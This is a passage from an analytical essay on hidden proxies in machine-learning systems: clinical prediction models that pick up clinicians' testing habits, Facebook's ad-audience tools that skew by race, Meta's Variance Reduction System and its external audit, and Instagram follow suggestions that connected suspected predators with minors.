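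Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, tested this more directly. Their model uses 39 routine blood measurements to predict which of 162 complications doctors will newly record in cancer patients within two years. The researchers fill in missing values so that the input doesn't show which tests a doctor ordered on a given day. The full model had an average AUC of 0.734. A model that received only the number of measurements and the time they covered, without the results, reached 0.649. Guessing would give 0.5, so the second model achieved almost two thirds of the full model's improvement over guessing, although the full model may identify many of the same patients from their blood values.

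When Lübberstedt and colleagues shuffled the measurements, so that potassium might appear where the model expected albumin, the AUC fell to 0.57. The amount of testing stayed the same, so they conclude that the predictions depend on the values. This is reasonable evidence that the values matter, but if they shuffled the measurements only after training, the nonsensical inputs could have worsened the predictions even if the model also relied heavily on timing.

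### Why more records may not settle it

Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026), in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, prove that the two influences can't in general be separated using records alone. Suppose doctors measure lactate, a marker of severe illness, in 40 of 100 patients and find it high in 30. Lactate might have been high in none of the 60 untested patients or in 20 of them, and the records would look the same. So the data don't determine how much of the link with survival comes from lactate and how much from the decision to test for it. Engineers often enter a code such as −1 when there is no result, which puts the doctor's decision in the column meant for the value.

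Comparing hospitals seems like a way out, since biology should be the same everywhere while habits of care differ. Shahin and colleagues show that this doesn't work either. Here are some invented figures for patients who all have the same vector:

| | Severely ill | Deaths among the mildly ill | Deaths among the severely ill | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 30% | 10% | 40% | 19% |
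| Hospital B | 50% | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| Hospital C | 50% | 10% | 28% | 19% |

The illness is equally deadly at hospitals A and B, but their overall death rates differ because one hospital's patients are more ill, which the vector doesn't capture. A and C have the same overall rate, though severe illness is less deadly at C. Comparing overall death rates between hospitals therefore doesn't show whether the biology is the same.

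This weakens one argument for Delphi-2M. Its average AUC was 0.67 on Danish records without retraining, compared with 0.69 on later British records. Shmatko and colleagues take the similar scores as a sign that many of the learned patterns reflect how diseases develop. They may be right, but the scores could also be similar because British and Danish doctors share many habits.

Shahin and colleagues mainly propose giving every patient the test, which removes the doctor's decision about whom to test from the data. This isn't always enough, because the test also has to capture the relevant part of the illness well. Another option is to deliberately vary who gets tested.

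### Comparing the two kinds of data

A sleep study records everyone who comes to the laboratory all night, whether or not anyone suspects heart disease. SleepFM's input is therefore mainly physiology. A model based on patient records receives physiology only where a clinician chose to measure it, so its input also reflects that choice.

Patterns of care still affect SleepFM in other ways. Most of the people in its data went to a sleep clinic because a doctor suspected a problem, so the results may not hold for the general population. The set of sensors varies with the type of study, even within one clinic, and could reveal what the doctor suspected. The outcomes come from patient records, so if people who sleep badly see doctors more often, they will receive more diagnoses, and SleepFM's predictions of those diagnoses will count as correct. This problem affects deaths less, and SleepFM predicted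 them with a C-index of 0.84, compared with 0.79 for personal details.

### What a clinician, a regulator and a patient can check

A clinician usually sees only the score and the patient. She can check whether the record or recording is correct, and can often order a direct test, such as HbA1c for diabetes. If the software allows it, she can also change one entry in a copy of the record, for instance by moving a blood test from 4 am to 4 pm, and see whether the score changes. Seeing which earlier patients the model treats as similar would help, but *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) points out that only people with direct access to the index of vectors can look them up.

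Some vectors are easier to read. In *Patient foundation model for risk stratification in low-risk overweight patients* (2026), each number in a patient's vector summarises the predicted probability of one named clinical event over time. A clinician can dispute a high number for heart failure, but can't tell from its label why the model made that forecast.

A regulator can demand evidence that no single clinician could collect. It should ask for results from other hospitals and later years, a comparison with predictions from age and sex alone, and a check that predicted risks match actual rates. For a record-based model, it should also ask how accurate a version is that receives only the times and counts of tests. It should ask for the cut-off date of the input as well, to check that comfort-care orders are excluded. With access to the model, the regulator's staff could test it themselves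 by removing or altering parts of the input.

Patients can check the least. In many countries they can ask for a copy of their records, have a wrong diagnosis corrected, and then ask the hospital to run the model again. A sleep recording has no comparable list of statements to correct, but a patient can still ask how many people with the same score later developed the disease and whether a direct test exists.

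### Does a validated prediction need an interpretation?

Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown that patients do better on them. An accurate forecast might likewise need no explanation, but the studies of SleepFM and Delphi-2M test only whether a model ranks or predicts past patients correctly, not what happens when doctors act on its output. Lübberstedt and colleagues accordingly say that their study doesn't support a clinical response to an individual patient's score.

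A trial can fill this gap without anyone interpreting the vectors. Shahin and colleagues mention CONCERN, a warning system that uses how nurses document their observations to predict when patients will deteriorate. Researchers evaluated it in a randomised trial at several sites. The signal is useful if it reflects nurses' concern and if acting on the warning helps, even though note-taking doesn't make patients worse.

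Interpretation becomes necessary when someone wants to change the cause of a risk. Agniel and colleagues point out that no clinician would delay a blood test to improve a patient's chance of survival. Interpretation also helps people anticipate when a forecast will stop working. If a hospital starts testing all its inpatients at 4 am, the hour of a test will no longer distinguish the sickest patients, and a model that relies on it will overestimate the risk for many of the less sick. Developers can recheck the model before the change if they know it uses the hour, but if they know only its past accuracy, they may not discover the problem until the model makes errors.

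A sleep clinic could reasonably study whether to offer memory tests to patients with a high dementia score from SleepFM, since the tests would provide separate evidence. But the score doesn't justify telling those patients that treating their sleep problems would lower their risk.

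## Facebook's lookalike audiences: race without a race field

What people do on a social network can be a proxy for their race, much as the hour of a blood test can be a proxy for a doctor's unrecorded worry. Facebook doesn't ask users for their race, but for several years it offered advertisers a tool that could turn a list of Black or white customers into a far larger audience that skewed toward the same race.

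### From a customer list to two million strangers

To use the tool, Lookalike Audiences, an advertiser uploads a list of customers with details such as email addresses and phone numbers. Facebook matches these details to accounts, then finds other users who share "common qualities" with the people on the list. The advertiser chooses a country and an audience size, from 1% to 10% of the users there. In the United States in 2019, the smallest option was about 2.3 million people. Facebook didn't publish how the tool measured resemblance, so outsiders can't say whether it compared embeddings. Facebook's documentation gave only two examples of the qualities the tool used, demographic information and interests.

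In March 2018, the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids discrimination in housing, including in advertisements. Under a settlement a year later, Facebook created a second version of the tool, Special Ad Audiences, for ads about housing, jobs and credit. It worked like the first but ignored users' age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, interests and ZIP code. Race isn't on this list, presumably because Facebook had no field for it. (Facebook did sort users by their behaviour into groups such as "African American (US)", and let advertisers target those groups until August 2020.)

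Facebook kept the original tool for other kinds of ads, so anyone with an advertiser's account could run both versions on the same list and see what removing the fields had changed.

### Source lists with a known make-up

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that “Don’t See Color”*, used public voter records from New York and North Carolina. Both states' records list each voter's gender and age, and North Carolina's also list race.

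To test gender, the researchers made seven lists of 10,000 voters, ranging from all women to all men, and built a Lookalike audience and a Special Ad audience from each. They showed every audience the same ad for Google's search page and used Facebook's figures to see who it reached. With the all-male list, men made up over 99% of the people reached through the Lookalike audience and over 95% through the Special Ad audience. With the all-female list, the shares of women were about 96% and 91%. Six lists from different age groups gave a similar result. The largest difference was for voters aged 65 and over, where the Special Ad audience was up to six years younger on average.

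Facebook doesn't report the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers used an indirect method. They set aside 900,000 other Black voters and 900,000 other white voters as reference lists. Facebook gives advertisers an estimate of how many people an ad could reach each day and lets them exclude one audience from another. In one example, an audience built from white voters had an estimated reach of 397,000. Excluding the white reference list lowered this to 360,000, so about 37,000 people were in both. The reference list alone had a reach of 81,000, so the audience contained about 46% of it. The researchers repeated this with the Black reference list, then used the same method for registered Democrats and Republicans.

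| Source list | Tool | Share of same group's reference list in audience | Share of other group's reference list in audience | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% | 3.8 |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% | 5.1 |
| White voters | Lookalike | 42.0% | 16.9% | 2.5 |
| White voters | Special Ad | 35.8% | 10.4% | 3.4 |
| Democrats | Lookalike | 51.6% | 31.8% | 1.6 |
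| Democrats | Special Ad | 42.2% | 25.8% | 1.6 |
| Republicans | Lookalike | 50.0% | 28.1% | 1.8 |
| Republicans | Special Ad | 47.0% | 25.0% | 1.9 |

Removing the fields didn't reduce the skew for any of the four lists, as measured by the ratio in the last column. Sapiezynski and colleagues describe the political skew as somewhat smaller with the new tool. That is true of the gap in percentage points for the Democratic list, but not of the ratios. When they repeated the race test with other random lists, Special Ad audiences from white voters were as skewed as Lookalike audiences, and those from Black voters were slightly more skewed. The figures cover only voters on the reference lists, but most members of these national audiences were not on those lists, and nobody outside Facebook knows their race.

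The researchers also tried the tool as an employer might. They generated 12 million email addresses by putting every combination of two to five letters in front of "@fb.com", and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to accounts, presumably its own employees'. When they showed a job ad to a Special Ad audience built from those accounts, 88% of the people it reached were men, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. Facebook's workforce was 63% male at the time, so the tool may have overrepresented men relative to the source list, although this was a single test.

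In *How Facebook’s Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity*, Zang independently repeated the race test in January 2020 and January 2021. Zang used reference lists of a million Black and a million white North Carolina voters to calculate the Black and white shares of the voters found in each audience. An unbiased tool would give about 50% for each group.

| Source list | Tool | Share from the source group, 2020 | Share from the source group, 2021 |
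|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 83% | 89% |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 83% | 76% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 73% | 71% |
| White voters | Special Ad | 83% | 81% |

The Special Ad figures rose to 97% in 2020 and 89% in 2021 with a list of Black voters who had typically Black names and lived in majority-Black ZIP codes. The tool ignored users' ZIP codes, but people who live in segregated areas may also behave more distinctively online.

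The results for other groups were less clear. In 2021, Special Ad audiences built from Asian voters were 36% Asian by this measure, against a baseline of 33%. For one kind of Hispanic list, the Hispanic share was 47% in the first year and 82% in the second, against a baseline of 50%. The replication strongly supports the finding for Black and white voters, but it doesn't show that audiences reflect the makeup of their source lists equally well for every group.

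### How ordinary columns add up to race

Suppose a social network has 10,000 users, half of them Black and half white. It records five yes-or-no facts about each user, such as whether they follow a particular radio station or live in a particular part of town. Each fact is true of 70% of the Black users and 30% of the white users, and within each group the five facts are independent. The network doesn't record race, and guessing it from any one fact would be right only 70% of the time.

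An advertiser uploads a list of Black customers. Each fact is true of about 70% of the people on the list but 50% of all users, so a simple tool would rank users by how many of the five facts are true of them. All five are true of 16.8% of the Black users (0.7⁵) and 0.24% of the white users (0.3⁵). The table shows who ranks highest when the tool has fewer columns.

| Columns used | Black users who match on all | White users who match on all | Share Black |
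|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,500 | 1,500 | 70% |
| 2 | 2,450 | 450 | 84% |
| 3 | 1,715 | 135 | 93% |
| 4 | 1,200 | 40 | 97% |
| 5 | 840 | 12 | 99% |

Deleting the part of town leaves the tool with four columns instead of five, and the top group goes from 99% Black to 97%. If the customer list were half Black and half white, each fact would be true of 50% of the list, the same as for all users, so the ranking would not favour either group. This is why the audiences in the experiments followed the racial make-up of the lists.

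In real data, facts about people overlap, so each new column adds less than it does here. But a large platform has far more than five columns, and some predict race much better than a 70 to 30 split does. Zang cites research finding that white Americans' social networks were on average 91% white, and Black Americans' were 83% Black. Nobody outside the company knows whether the tool used friendships.

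Sapiezynski and colleagues don't think Facebook implemented Special Ad Audiences incorrectly or broke the settlement. If the task was to find people who resembled the customers, the tool may have done it well. The result is wrong by a standard from civil rights law, which an auditor couldn't have derived from the training data.

### A second settlement

In June 2022, the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* that it had sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, and settled the case. Meta agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads by the end of the year. It also paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act allowed.

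The department alleged that Facebook had let the tool's algorithm consider race, religion and sex. This seems to conflict with Facebook's removal of fields in 2019. But the complaint treats the two versions of the tool as one, so the allegation may refer partly to the older version. The parties settled, so the court didn't have to decide.

The complaint also covered how Facebook delivers an ad after the advertiser has chosen an audience. Facebook shows the ad to only some of the eligible people, picking those it expects to respond. Sapiezynski and colleagues had shown that this step can create a skew by itself. They ran three job ads to one Special Ad audience built from random users. Men made up 54% of the people who saw a generic job ad, 66% of those who saw an ad for jobs in artificial intelligence, and 28% of those who saw one for supermarket jobs. Fixing the audience tool would not have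 removed this skew, so the settlement also required Meta to build a system to correct the delivery of housing ads.

### Steering an ad back towards its eligible audience

The result was the Variance Reduction System. An impression is one showing of an ad to one person. For each housing ad, Meta first looks at the users who fit the advertiser's criteria and calculates what share of all the ad impressions they received in the past 30 days went to each group. This gives the eligible share $e_g$ for group $g$. It then calculates the group's share $d_g$ of the housing ad's own impressions. The variance, which is not what statisticians mean by the word, is

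$$\text{variance} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_g \lvert e_g - d_g \rvert .$$

Suppose an ad's eligible audience is 20% Black, 15% Hispanic, 55% white and 10% everyone else, and those groups receive 12%, 13%, 67% and 8% of its impressions. The differences are 8, 2, 12 and 2 points, and half their sum is 12 points. Meta would have to move 12 of every 100 impressions between groups to match the eligible audience.

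It does this by changing bids in the automatic auction that decides which ad fills each space on a user's screen. The system multiplies a housing ad's bid by one fixed factor to make the ad more likely to win, or by another to make it less likely. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) explains how Meta chose these factors from past auctions. In those auctions, the factor for raising bids would have put the ad first about 40% of the time, and the factor for lowering them would have put it last about 85% of the time.

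To decide whose bids to raise, the system needs information about which groups users belong to, but Meta didn't want to give the component that makes this decision anyone's gender or race. The component instead receives an embedding of the user, along with the groups that are currently seeing too little or too much of the ad. Meta trains the embedding to predict which ads people click, without using fields that contain protected attributes or are derived from them.

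The component learns from batch totals. Suppose women have seen too little of an ad, and the system raises its bid for a batch of users that turns out to contain seven women and three men. The batch's training score is 7 − 3 = 4, and the network has to output one number per user so that the ten numbers add up to 4. Over many batches with different mixtures, it can get the totals right only by giving women about +1 and men about −1, which requires distinguishing them by their embeddings.

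The component is in effect a probe for gender, and a second one does the same for estimated race, though Timmaraju and colleagues don't describe them this way. Meta's correction seems to depend on behaviour revealing attributes the company has deleted, which is also why the 2019 correction failed. In a two-week test on real ads, the better version of the system cut the share of ads with a variance above 10% by 76% for gender and 54% for race. These reductions would be hard to explain if the embeddings contained no information about either attribute, and successful concept erasure would have disabled the system.

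Meta calculates the gender totals from what users have entered. It estimates the race totals with a standard method that combines data on the racial make-up of each surname and ZIP code. Under the 2022 settlement, Meta uses ZIP codes to estimate race, although the 2019 settlement had made Facebook's tool ignore them.

### Targets and a reviewer

Meta and the department agreed on targets in January 2023, as the U.S. Department of Justice reported in *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. The targets set the share of housing ads whose variance must stay within a limit, and they came into force in stages. These are the full requirements:

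| Variance | Ads with at least 300 impressions | Ads with at least 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, at most 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Gender, at most 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checks compliance. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, with the department's consent. The agreement entitles Guidehouse to any information it needs for verification, but *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the firm gets quite limited information in practice. Every four months, Meta sends it a table with each ad's eligible and actual impressions by group. Guidehouse recalculates the variances and counts how many ads are within the limits. It runs no ads of its own, so it has little means of checking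 whether the impressions in the table are right. Meta also adds random noise to the counts to protect users' privacy, and hasn't told Guidehouse how much.

### What the targets leave out

One of Imana and colleagues' three objections to the targets themselves is that they are based on impressions rather than people. If men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, showing an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman gives a variance of zero.

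The targets also count every ad equally, whatever its size, so Meta could meet a target of 81% while leaving out the largest 19% of ads. Imana and colleagues had no such data for housing ads, so they estimated the effect using 32,867 political ads from Meta's public library. The largest 19% of those ads accounted for 79% of all impressions. The study doesn't show that Meta has left out its largest ads, but Guidehouse could check by comparing the sizes of the ads that meet the limits with those that don't.

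Finally, Meta can meet the targets by levelling down, which means showing the ad to fewer people in the favoured group without showing it to more people in the other.

### Buying the same ad twice

To test the system, Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical ads for things like golf, hair products and university courses. They labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which turns the system on. The audiences came from North Carolina voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women, and each ad had a one-day budget of $20.

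The system worked by its own measure, bringing the variance for race from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 tests. There was less to correct for gender, since 15 of the 18 ads were below 5% without it. This evidence is partly circular, because outsiders can't see Meta's eligible shares and the researchers estimated them from the average delivery of the ads with the system on. But their estimate of 42% Black users is probably sound, because it is close to the 43% they got by checking how many people on their lists Facebook had matched to accounts.

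With the correction on, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12% more. Both groups saw less of the hair-product ad in four of six tests. The two ads in each pair went to separate audiences to stop them from bidding against each other, so competing advertisers could account for some of the difference. Three repetitions with new audiences make it unlikely that this explains the average.

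Meta has also extended the system to job and credit ads, which the settlement didn't require. Black users made up 60–65% of the people shown the hair-product ad with no label, 43–44% with the housing label, and 55–60% with the job or credit label. The job and credit results were much closer to having no correction. These results come from one ad and three audiences, but an auditor should be wary of assuming that a voluntary promise is as strong as a court-approved one.

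As an alternative, Imana and colleagues split the $20 into four separate $5 campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In most comparisons, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. The split is also much easier to explain. A landlord usually couldn't set it up, because he doesn't know the race of the people he wants to reach. Meta would have to sort them using its own estimates.

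### Measuring what the first settlement removed

Everyone who detected or corrected the racial skew needed data on race. Sapiezynski and colleagues, Zang, and Imana and colleagues took it from voter records. Meta estimates it, and Guidehouse relies on Meta's estimates. A company that deletes a sensitive field and has no other way to measure that trait can't tell whether the outcome has changed, even though it can truthfully say that its system doesn't use the field.

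Errors in inferred race can also hide a real skew in ad delivery, as Imana, Korolova and Heidemann show in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*. Suppose an ad reaches 60 of every 1,000 Black users and 40 of every 1,000 white users. If one in five people under each inferred label belongs to the other group, the measured rates are 56 and 44, and the gap shrinks from 20 to 12. An auditor with a small sample might then attribute the gap to chance. The paper offers a correction for auditors who know the error rates, but it is unclear whether Meta's system corrects for these errors.

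Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, and it isn't clear what has happened to the system since. The U.S. Department of Justice's page *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, as updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports, from June 2023 to October 2024. The department's page *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Compliance With Settlement Agreement*, dated the same month, contains only its title.

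An outside auditor could still test the correction by repeating the paired ads, at about $40 a pair, as long as Meta keeps the housing label and lets advertisers upload lists. If both ads in a pair now reached the same mix of people, and that mix was far from the make-up of the matched list, this would suggest that Meta had weakened the correction or switched it off. The auditor would need voter records that include race, which only a few states publish.

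## Instagram's follow suggestions to predatory accounts

Unlike Facebook's audience tool, which used a customer list that an advertiser uploaded, Instagram's follow suggestions are based on what each user has already done in the app. In 2019, staff at Meta, then called Facebook, found that the suggestions might be helping adults who preyed on children find more children.

### What the 2019 study found

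Meta's executives shared the study, "Inappropriate Interactions with Children on Instagram", in June 2019. In May 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) showed it in court as evidence that Meta had spent too little on Instagram's safety, during an antitrust case over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. According to Bloomberg Law's *Instagram Suggested 'Groomers' Connect With Minors, FTC Says* (2025), minors made up 27% of the follow suggestions that Instagram gave to "groomers", compared with 7% of those it gave to adults overall. Over three months, Instagram suggested about 2 million minors' accounts to groomers. According to a slide reproduced in *Matching Teens to "Groomers" Was Once Part of This Company's Business* (Taibbi, 2025), 22% of these suggestions led to a follow request.

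Taibbi multiplies the last two figures, which would mean that 440,000 minors received a follow request from a groomer. But the 22% is a share of suggestions, not of the 2 million minors. Instagram may have suggested one minor to many groomers, so the figures don't show how many requests groomers sent or how many minors received one.

Meta used "groomer" for accounts it had identified as behaving in a predatory way towards children. Reports of the trial don't explain what behaviour counted or how Meta detected it, but following many children may have been one of the signs. If so, Meta had selected accounts whose history would lead almost any recommender to suggest more children, and the gap between 27% and 7% partly reflects that selection. The suggestions would be just as dangerous, but the gap would be a poor measure of how much Instagram added to what these adults were already doing.

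Meta called the FTC's evidence "out-of-context and years-old documents". It said it had started restricting recommendations for potentially suspicious adults in 2018 and had added stronger protections since. Guy Rosen, its chief information security officer, testified that the whole industry faces these difficulties. Taibbi grants that the study shows executives were concerned. However, staff measured the 27% after the 2018 work had already begun. According to a planning document for the first half of 2019, Instagram's safety team was too small for major proactive work on several problems, including some forms of child exploitation.

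### Accounts as words in a sentence

Facebook's *Powered by AI* (2019) describes how Instagram learned vectors for accounts using ig2vec, a method adapted from word2vec. It treats the sequence of accounts a person interacts with, for instance by liking their posts, like the words in a sentence. Accounts that people tend to visit in the same session get similar vectors. The software can then find any account's nearest neighbours among millions of others by cosine similarity or dot product.

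Facebook's engineers chose this method because Instagram's communities, from Arabic calligraphy to model trains to slime, were too varied for models based on the content of posts. Ig2vec could serve such interests, including harmful ones, without anyone listing them first.

Suppose a log contains a million sessions, and the accounts of two 14-year-olds who live in different states and have never met each appear in 100 of them. By chance, the accounts would appear together in 100 × 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.01 sessions. If a few adults who look for children's accounts visit both in 20 sessions, the actual count is 2,000 times the expected one, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 7.6. The teenagers' own friends rarely visit both accounts, so nearly all the evidence that the accounts belong together comes from these adults. One such pair has little influence on training, but thousands of them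 would form a pattern. The recommender could then suggest one teenager's account to another adult who likes the other teenager's posts.

This log has no column for age or harm, and the same arithmetic brings together two accounts about vintage tractors.

Facebook's engineers tested each version of the vectors with a probe that predicted an account's topic, but this test could easily miss the problem. The probe might correctly label two teenagers' accounts "gymnastics" even if their vectors are close mainly because the same adults seek out both.

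User feedback might not reveal the problem either. Instagram ranked posts on Explore, its page for discovering new content, by adding up the predicted chances that the viewer would like or save a post and subtracting the chance of a negative reaction, such as asking for fewer posts like it. These are all the viewer's reactions, so a child's fear of a stranger's attention wouldn't lower the score that led the stranger to the child.

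### Why the link to embeddings is an inference

The 2019 study, as reported, doesn't identify the model that produced the follow suggestions. Facebook described ig2vec as part of Explore, which was using a newer design by 2023, according to Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023). Instagram wrote on its technical blog, Instagram Engineering, that vectors representing activity across the whole app can help models that serve only one part of it. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that follow suggestions also used account vectors.

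Meta's *Instagram Suggested Accounts AI system*, a public explanation updated in March 2025, doesn't mention embeddings. It says the system collects candidate accounts, such as followers of the accounts a user already follows and accounts related to topics the user recently engaged with. The system then ranks them using predictions such as how likely the user is to follow each account and how likely that account is to follow back. If the 2019 system was designed with similar goals, it counted a groomer's follow request to a child as a successful suggestion.

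The evidence that Instagram's suggestions relied on some kind of co-occurrence is stronger than the evidence that they relied on embeddings. *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, 2026) cites internal tests from June 2019 in which users who followed minors' accounts were shown similar accounts to follow, and photos of teenagers in Explore. Either account vectors or a simple count of shared followers would produce this result. (The court's copy of the groomer study gives 26% instead of 27%.)

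### Tests from outside the company

In June 2023, The Wall Street Journal and the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that Instagram's recommendations were connecting buyers and sellers of child sexual abuse material. A letter from the Senate Judiciary Committee, *Report of Instagram's Algorithm Facilitating Pedophile Networks*, summarises their tests. After a test account viewed one account in the network, Instagram immediately suggested others belonging to sellers and buyers. A nearest-neighbour lookup can start from a single account. The test shows that the network's accounts were close together by whatever measure Instagram used, but not what that measure was.

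*On Instagram, a Jewelry Ad Draws Solicitations for Sex With a 5-Year-Old* (Keller and Valentino-DeVries, 2024) reports a related effect in advertising. The New York Times ran ads for the same children's products with and without a child in the picture, targeting interests whose audience Meta estimated to be 68% female. Men made up 64% of the people who saw the ads without a child and 95% of those who saw the ads with one. Several convicted sex offenders responded to the ads.

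Dean Eckles, a former Facebook data scientist, thought image-recognition tools were probably part of the cause, because they match a new picture to people who engaged with similar ones. If he is right, a content encoder can serve a harmful interest as well as an ID embedding can, even when the picture is new.

Meta objected that the test was artificial and that low-quality ads from new accounts had attracted more men. Piotr Sapiezynski, who also tested Facebook's audience tool, replied that low quality doesn't explain the difference between the two kinds of ad, which seems right because both came from the same new accounts. Competition from other advertisers for women's attention could explain why even the ads showing only products reached mostly men, but not why the share of men rose to 95% for the other ads. The test doesn't show how many of those men had a harmful interest.

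### Rules added around the recommender

Instagram applies its safety rules to follow suggestions after the model has ranked the candidates. These rules can remove a suggestion without changing any vectors, so engineers don't have to find a direction in the embedding space that represents danger.

One kind of rule relies on a separate classifier for suspicious adults. In 2021, Meta introduced technology that looks for signs such as a teenager having blocked an adult. It stops the adults it identifies from finding or following teenagers, and Instagram no longer suggests these adults and teenagers to each other. But such signs appear only after a child has had an unwelcome encounter.

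An internal audit in 2022 found that Instagram had recommended 1.4 million potential violators of its rules on contact with children to teenagers in a single day, according to a court filing quoted in After Babel's *Meta's Child Sex-Trafficking Problem*. This is the best available figure on what the technology missed, but it doesn't prove that the block failed for the adults it covered, because "potential" may be a looser category than the one that triggers the block. It does suggest that the block covered too few of the adults whom Meta had some reason to suspect.

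Meta can follow a rule about pairs of accounts without identifying predators. In August 2026, the New Mexico court ordered Meta never to recommend a minor's account to an adult who isn't already connected to it. Adults can still search by name for a child they know. At the 2019 rates, this rule would have removed 27% of follow suggestions to groomers and 7% of those to adults overall, which is a small loss for ordinary users.

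The rule works only if Meta knows who is a minor. The court called age verification the key to making the platforms safe for adolescents. It found that verification is much harder near age 13 than near 18, because younger users have few identity documents or purchases to check. A federal law on children's privacy also limits the data that Meta can collect to train an age classifier. WLRN's *Florida taking next step against Instagram after rejecting nationwide settlement* (2026) reports on a motion in which Florida's attorney general quotes a Meta document where the company admits it lacked a classifier for children under 13.

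The court ordered Meta to try to develop one within two years. When Meta believes someone is under 18 but can't estimate a precise age, it must treat the person as a minor until they prove otherwise. When it removes a child under 13, it must also check the child's friends. This check relies on the same tendency of similar people to cluster that made the suggestions dangerous. Meta also agreed to "robust" age checks in a $17 billion settlement with 47 states, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*.

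The rule as written depends on who owns the account, so even perfect age checks may not protect children who appear in accounts owned by adults. Keller and Valentino-DeVries mention an earlier investigation that found thousands of accounts run by parents for their young daughters, many of which attracted sexualised messages from men.

The remaining protection is to change the defaults. Meta's researchers recommended in 2019 that teenagers' accounts be private by default, according to After Babel. In September 2024, Meta introduced Teen Accounts, which are private by default and block messages from strangers. A year later, Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) tested Instagram with accounts posing as minors and found that it still recommended adult strangers to them in many cases. The test shows that the protections sometimes failed, but a handful of test accounts can't show how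 often they fail for real teenagers.

Repeating the 2019 measurement would be the most direct test of all these rules, but it isn't clear whether Meta has done so. The New Mexico order requires Meta to report on its own compliance twice a year, but the court refused to appoint a monitor and set no target for follow suggestions. The order also applies only in New Mexico, and *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) notes that it gives Meta no deadline to introduce the measures. An auditor should ask Meta for updated monthly versions of the 2019 percentages, using its best estimate of each user's age instead of the age the user entered. The request should also cover accounts that show children but belong to adults.

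### What a company can foresee

A company can be responsible for what its model suggests even if the model has no concept of a child or of harm, because the company can still foresee what the model will do. The New Mexico court compared Meta's platforms to a factory and the harm to children to its pollution, an analogy that Meta's own lawyers had introduced to argue for a narrower remedy. A factory owner is likewise responsible for pollution, even though the factory's equipment contains no representation of the harm it causes.

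Meta had reason to expect the problem before it had the figures. In May 2018, Rosen wrote to Adam Mosseri, later the head of Instagram, that he was worried about grooming and that they would probably find work to do on Instagram because its users were younger. Anyone who knew the recommender could serve interests nobody had listed could also have expected some of those interests to be harmful.

After June 2019, Meta had measured the problem. To calculate the 27% figure, staff needed a list of suspected groomers and an age for each suggested account. So the company had categories that the recommender may have lacked, and could have used them to block suggestions. In Meta's defence, staff may have identified the groomers only after the suggestions were made, or the labels may have been too unreliable to justify banning anyone. But withholding suggestions of children's accounts is a much milder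 step than a ban, and would do very little harm to a wrongly suspected adult.

The court found that Instagram recommends children's accounts to predators when its algorithms predict engagement, and that these connections cause the most significant harm in exploitation cases. Meta argued that the state's claim was barred by Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The court disagreed because the claim concerned Meta's design choices.

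The court nevertheless refused to order any change to the algorithms. Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness on recommendation algorithms, had testified that Meta could give more weight to safety and well-being in what it optimises. The court found the state's requests too vague and thought they would probably violate Section 230 and the First Amendment by changing how Instagram displays content. For now, the ruling holds Meta responsible for what its recommendations do but lets it choose how to train the algorithms. Meta has said it will appeal.

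This relies mostly on rules outside the model, and someone has to think of a harm before writing a rule against it. The case for expecting Meta to foresee a harm is very strong for adults seeking children and weaker for harms that nobody has yet described. Meta could look for some of those by finding the nearest neighbours, in the embedding, of accounts it has already removed for abuse and having trained staff examine what the neighbours have in common. The neighbours would only be leads for investigation, since an account can be close to an abuser's because it belongs to a victim.

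## X's published ranking code: what an auditor can and cannot read

Meta never published the model behind Instagram's 2019 follow suggestions, so outsiders have to infer how it worked. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code that fills its For You feed, so an auditor can read far more. But many of the feed's decisions depend on learned vectors, and the auditor can't tell what those vectors contain from the code alone.

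X has two public repositories, which are easy to confuse. Twitter published the first in March 2023. X updated it that July and again in September 2025, when it connected the feed to Grok, X's language model. The second repository, from January 2026, is a rewrite. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), Elon Musk, X's owner, promised a new version every four weeks. But X's own guide lists only one update, on 15 May. A much larger update followed on 13 August, when X added the working weights of its ranking formula, as Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*.

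Both repositories contain a model called Phoenix. It is a spare ranking model, off by default, in the first repository, but it runs the feed in the second.

### How Phoenix matches a viewer to a post

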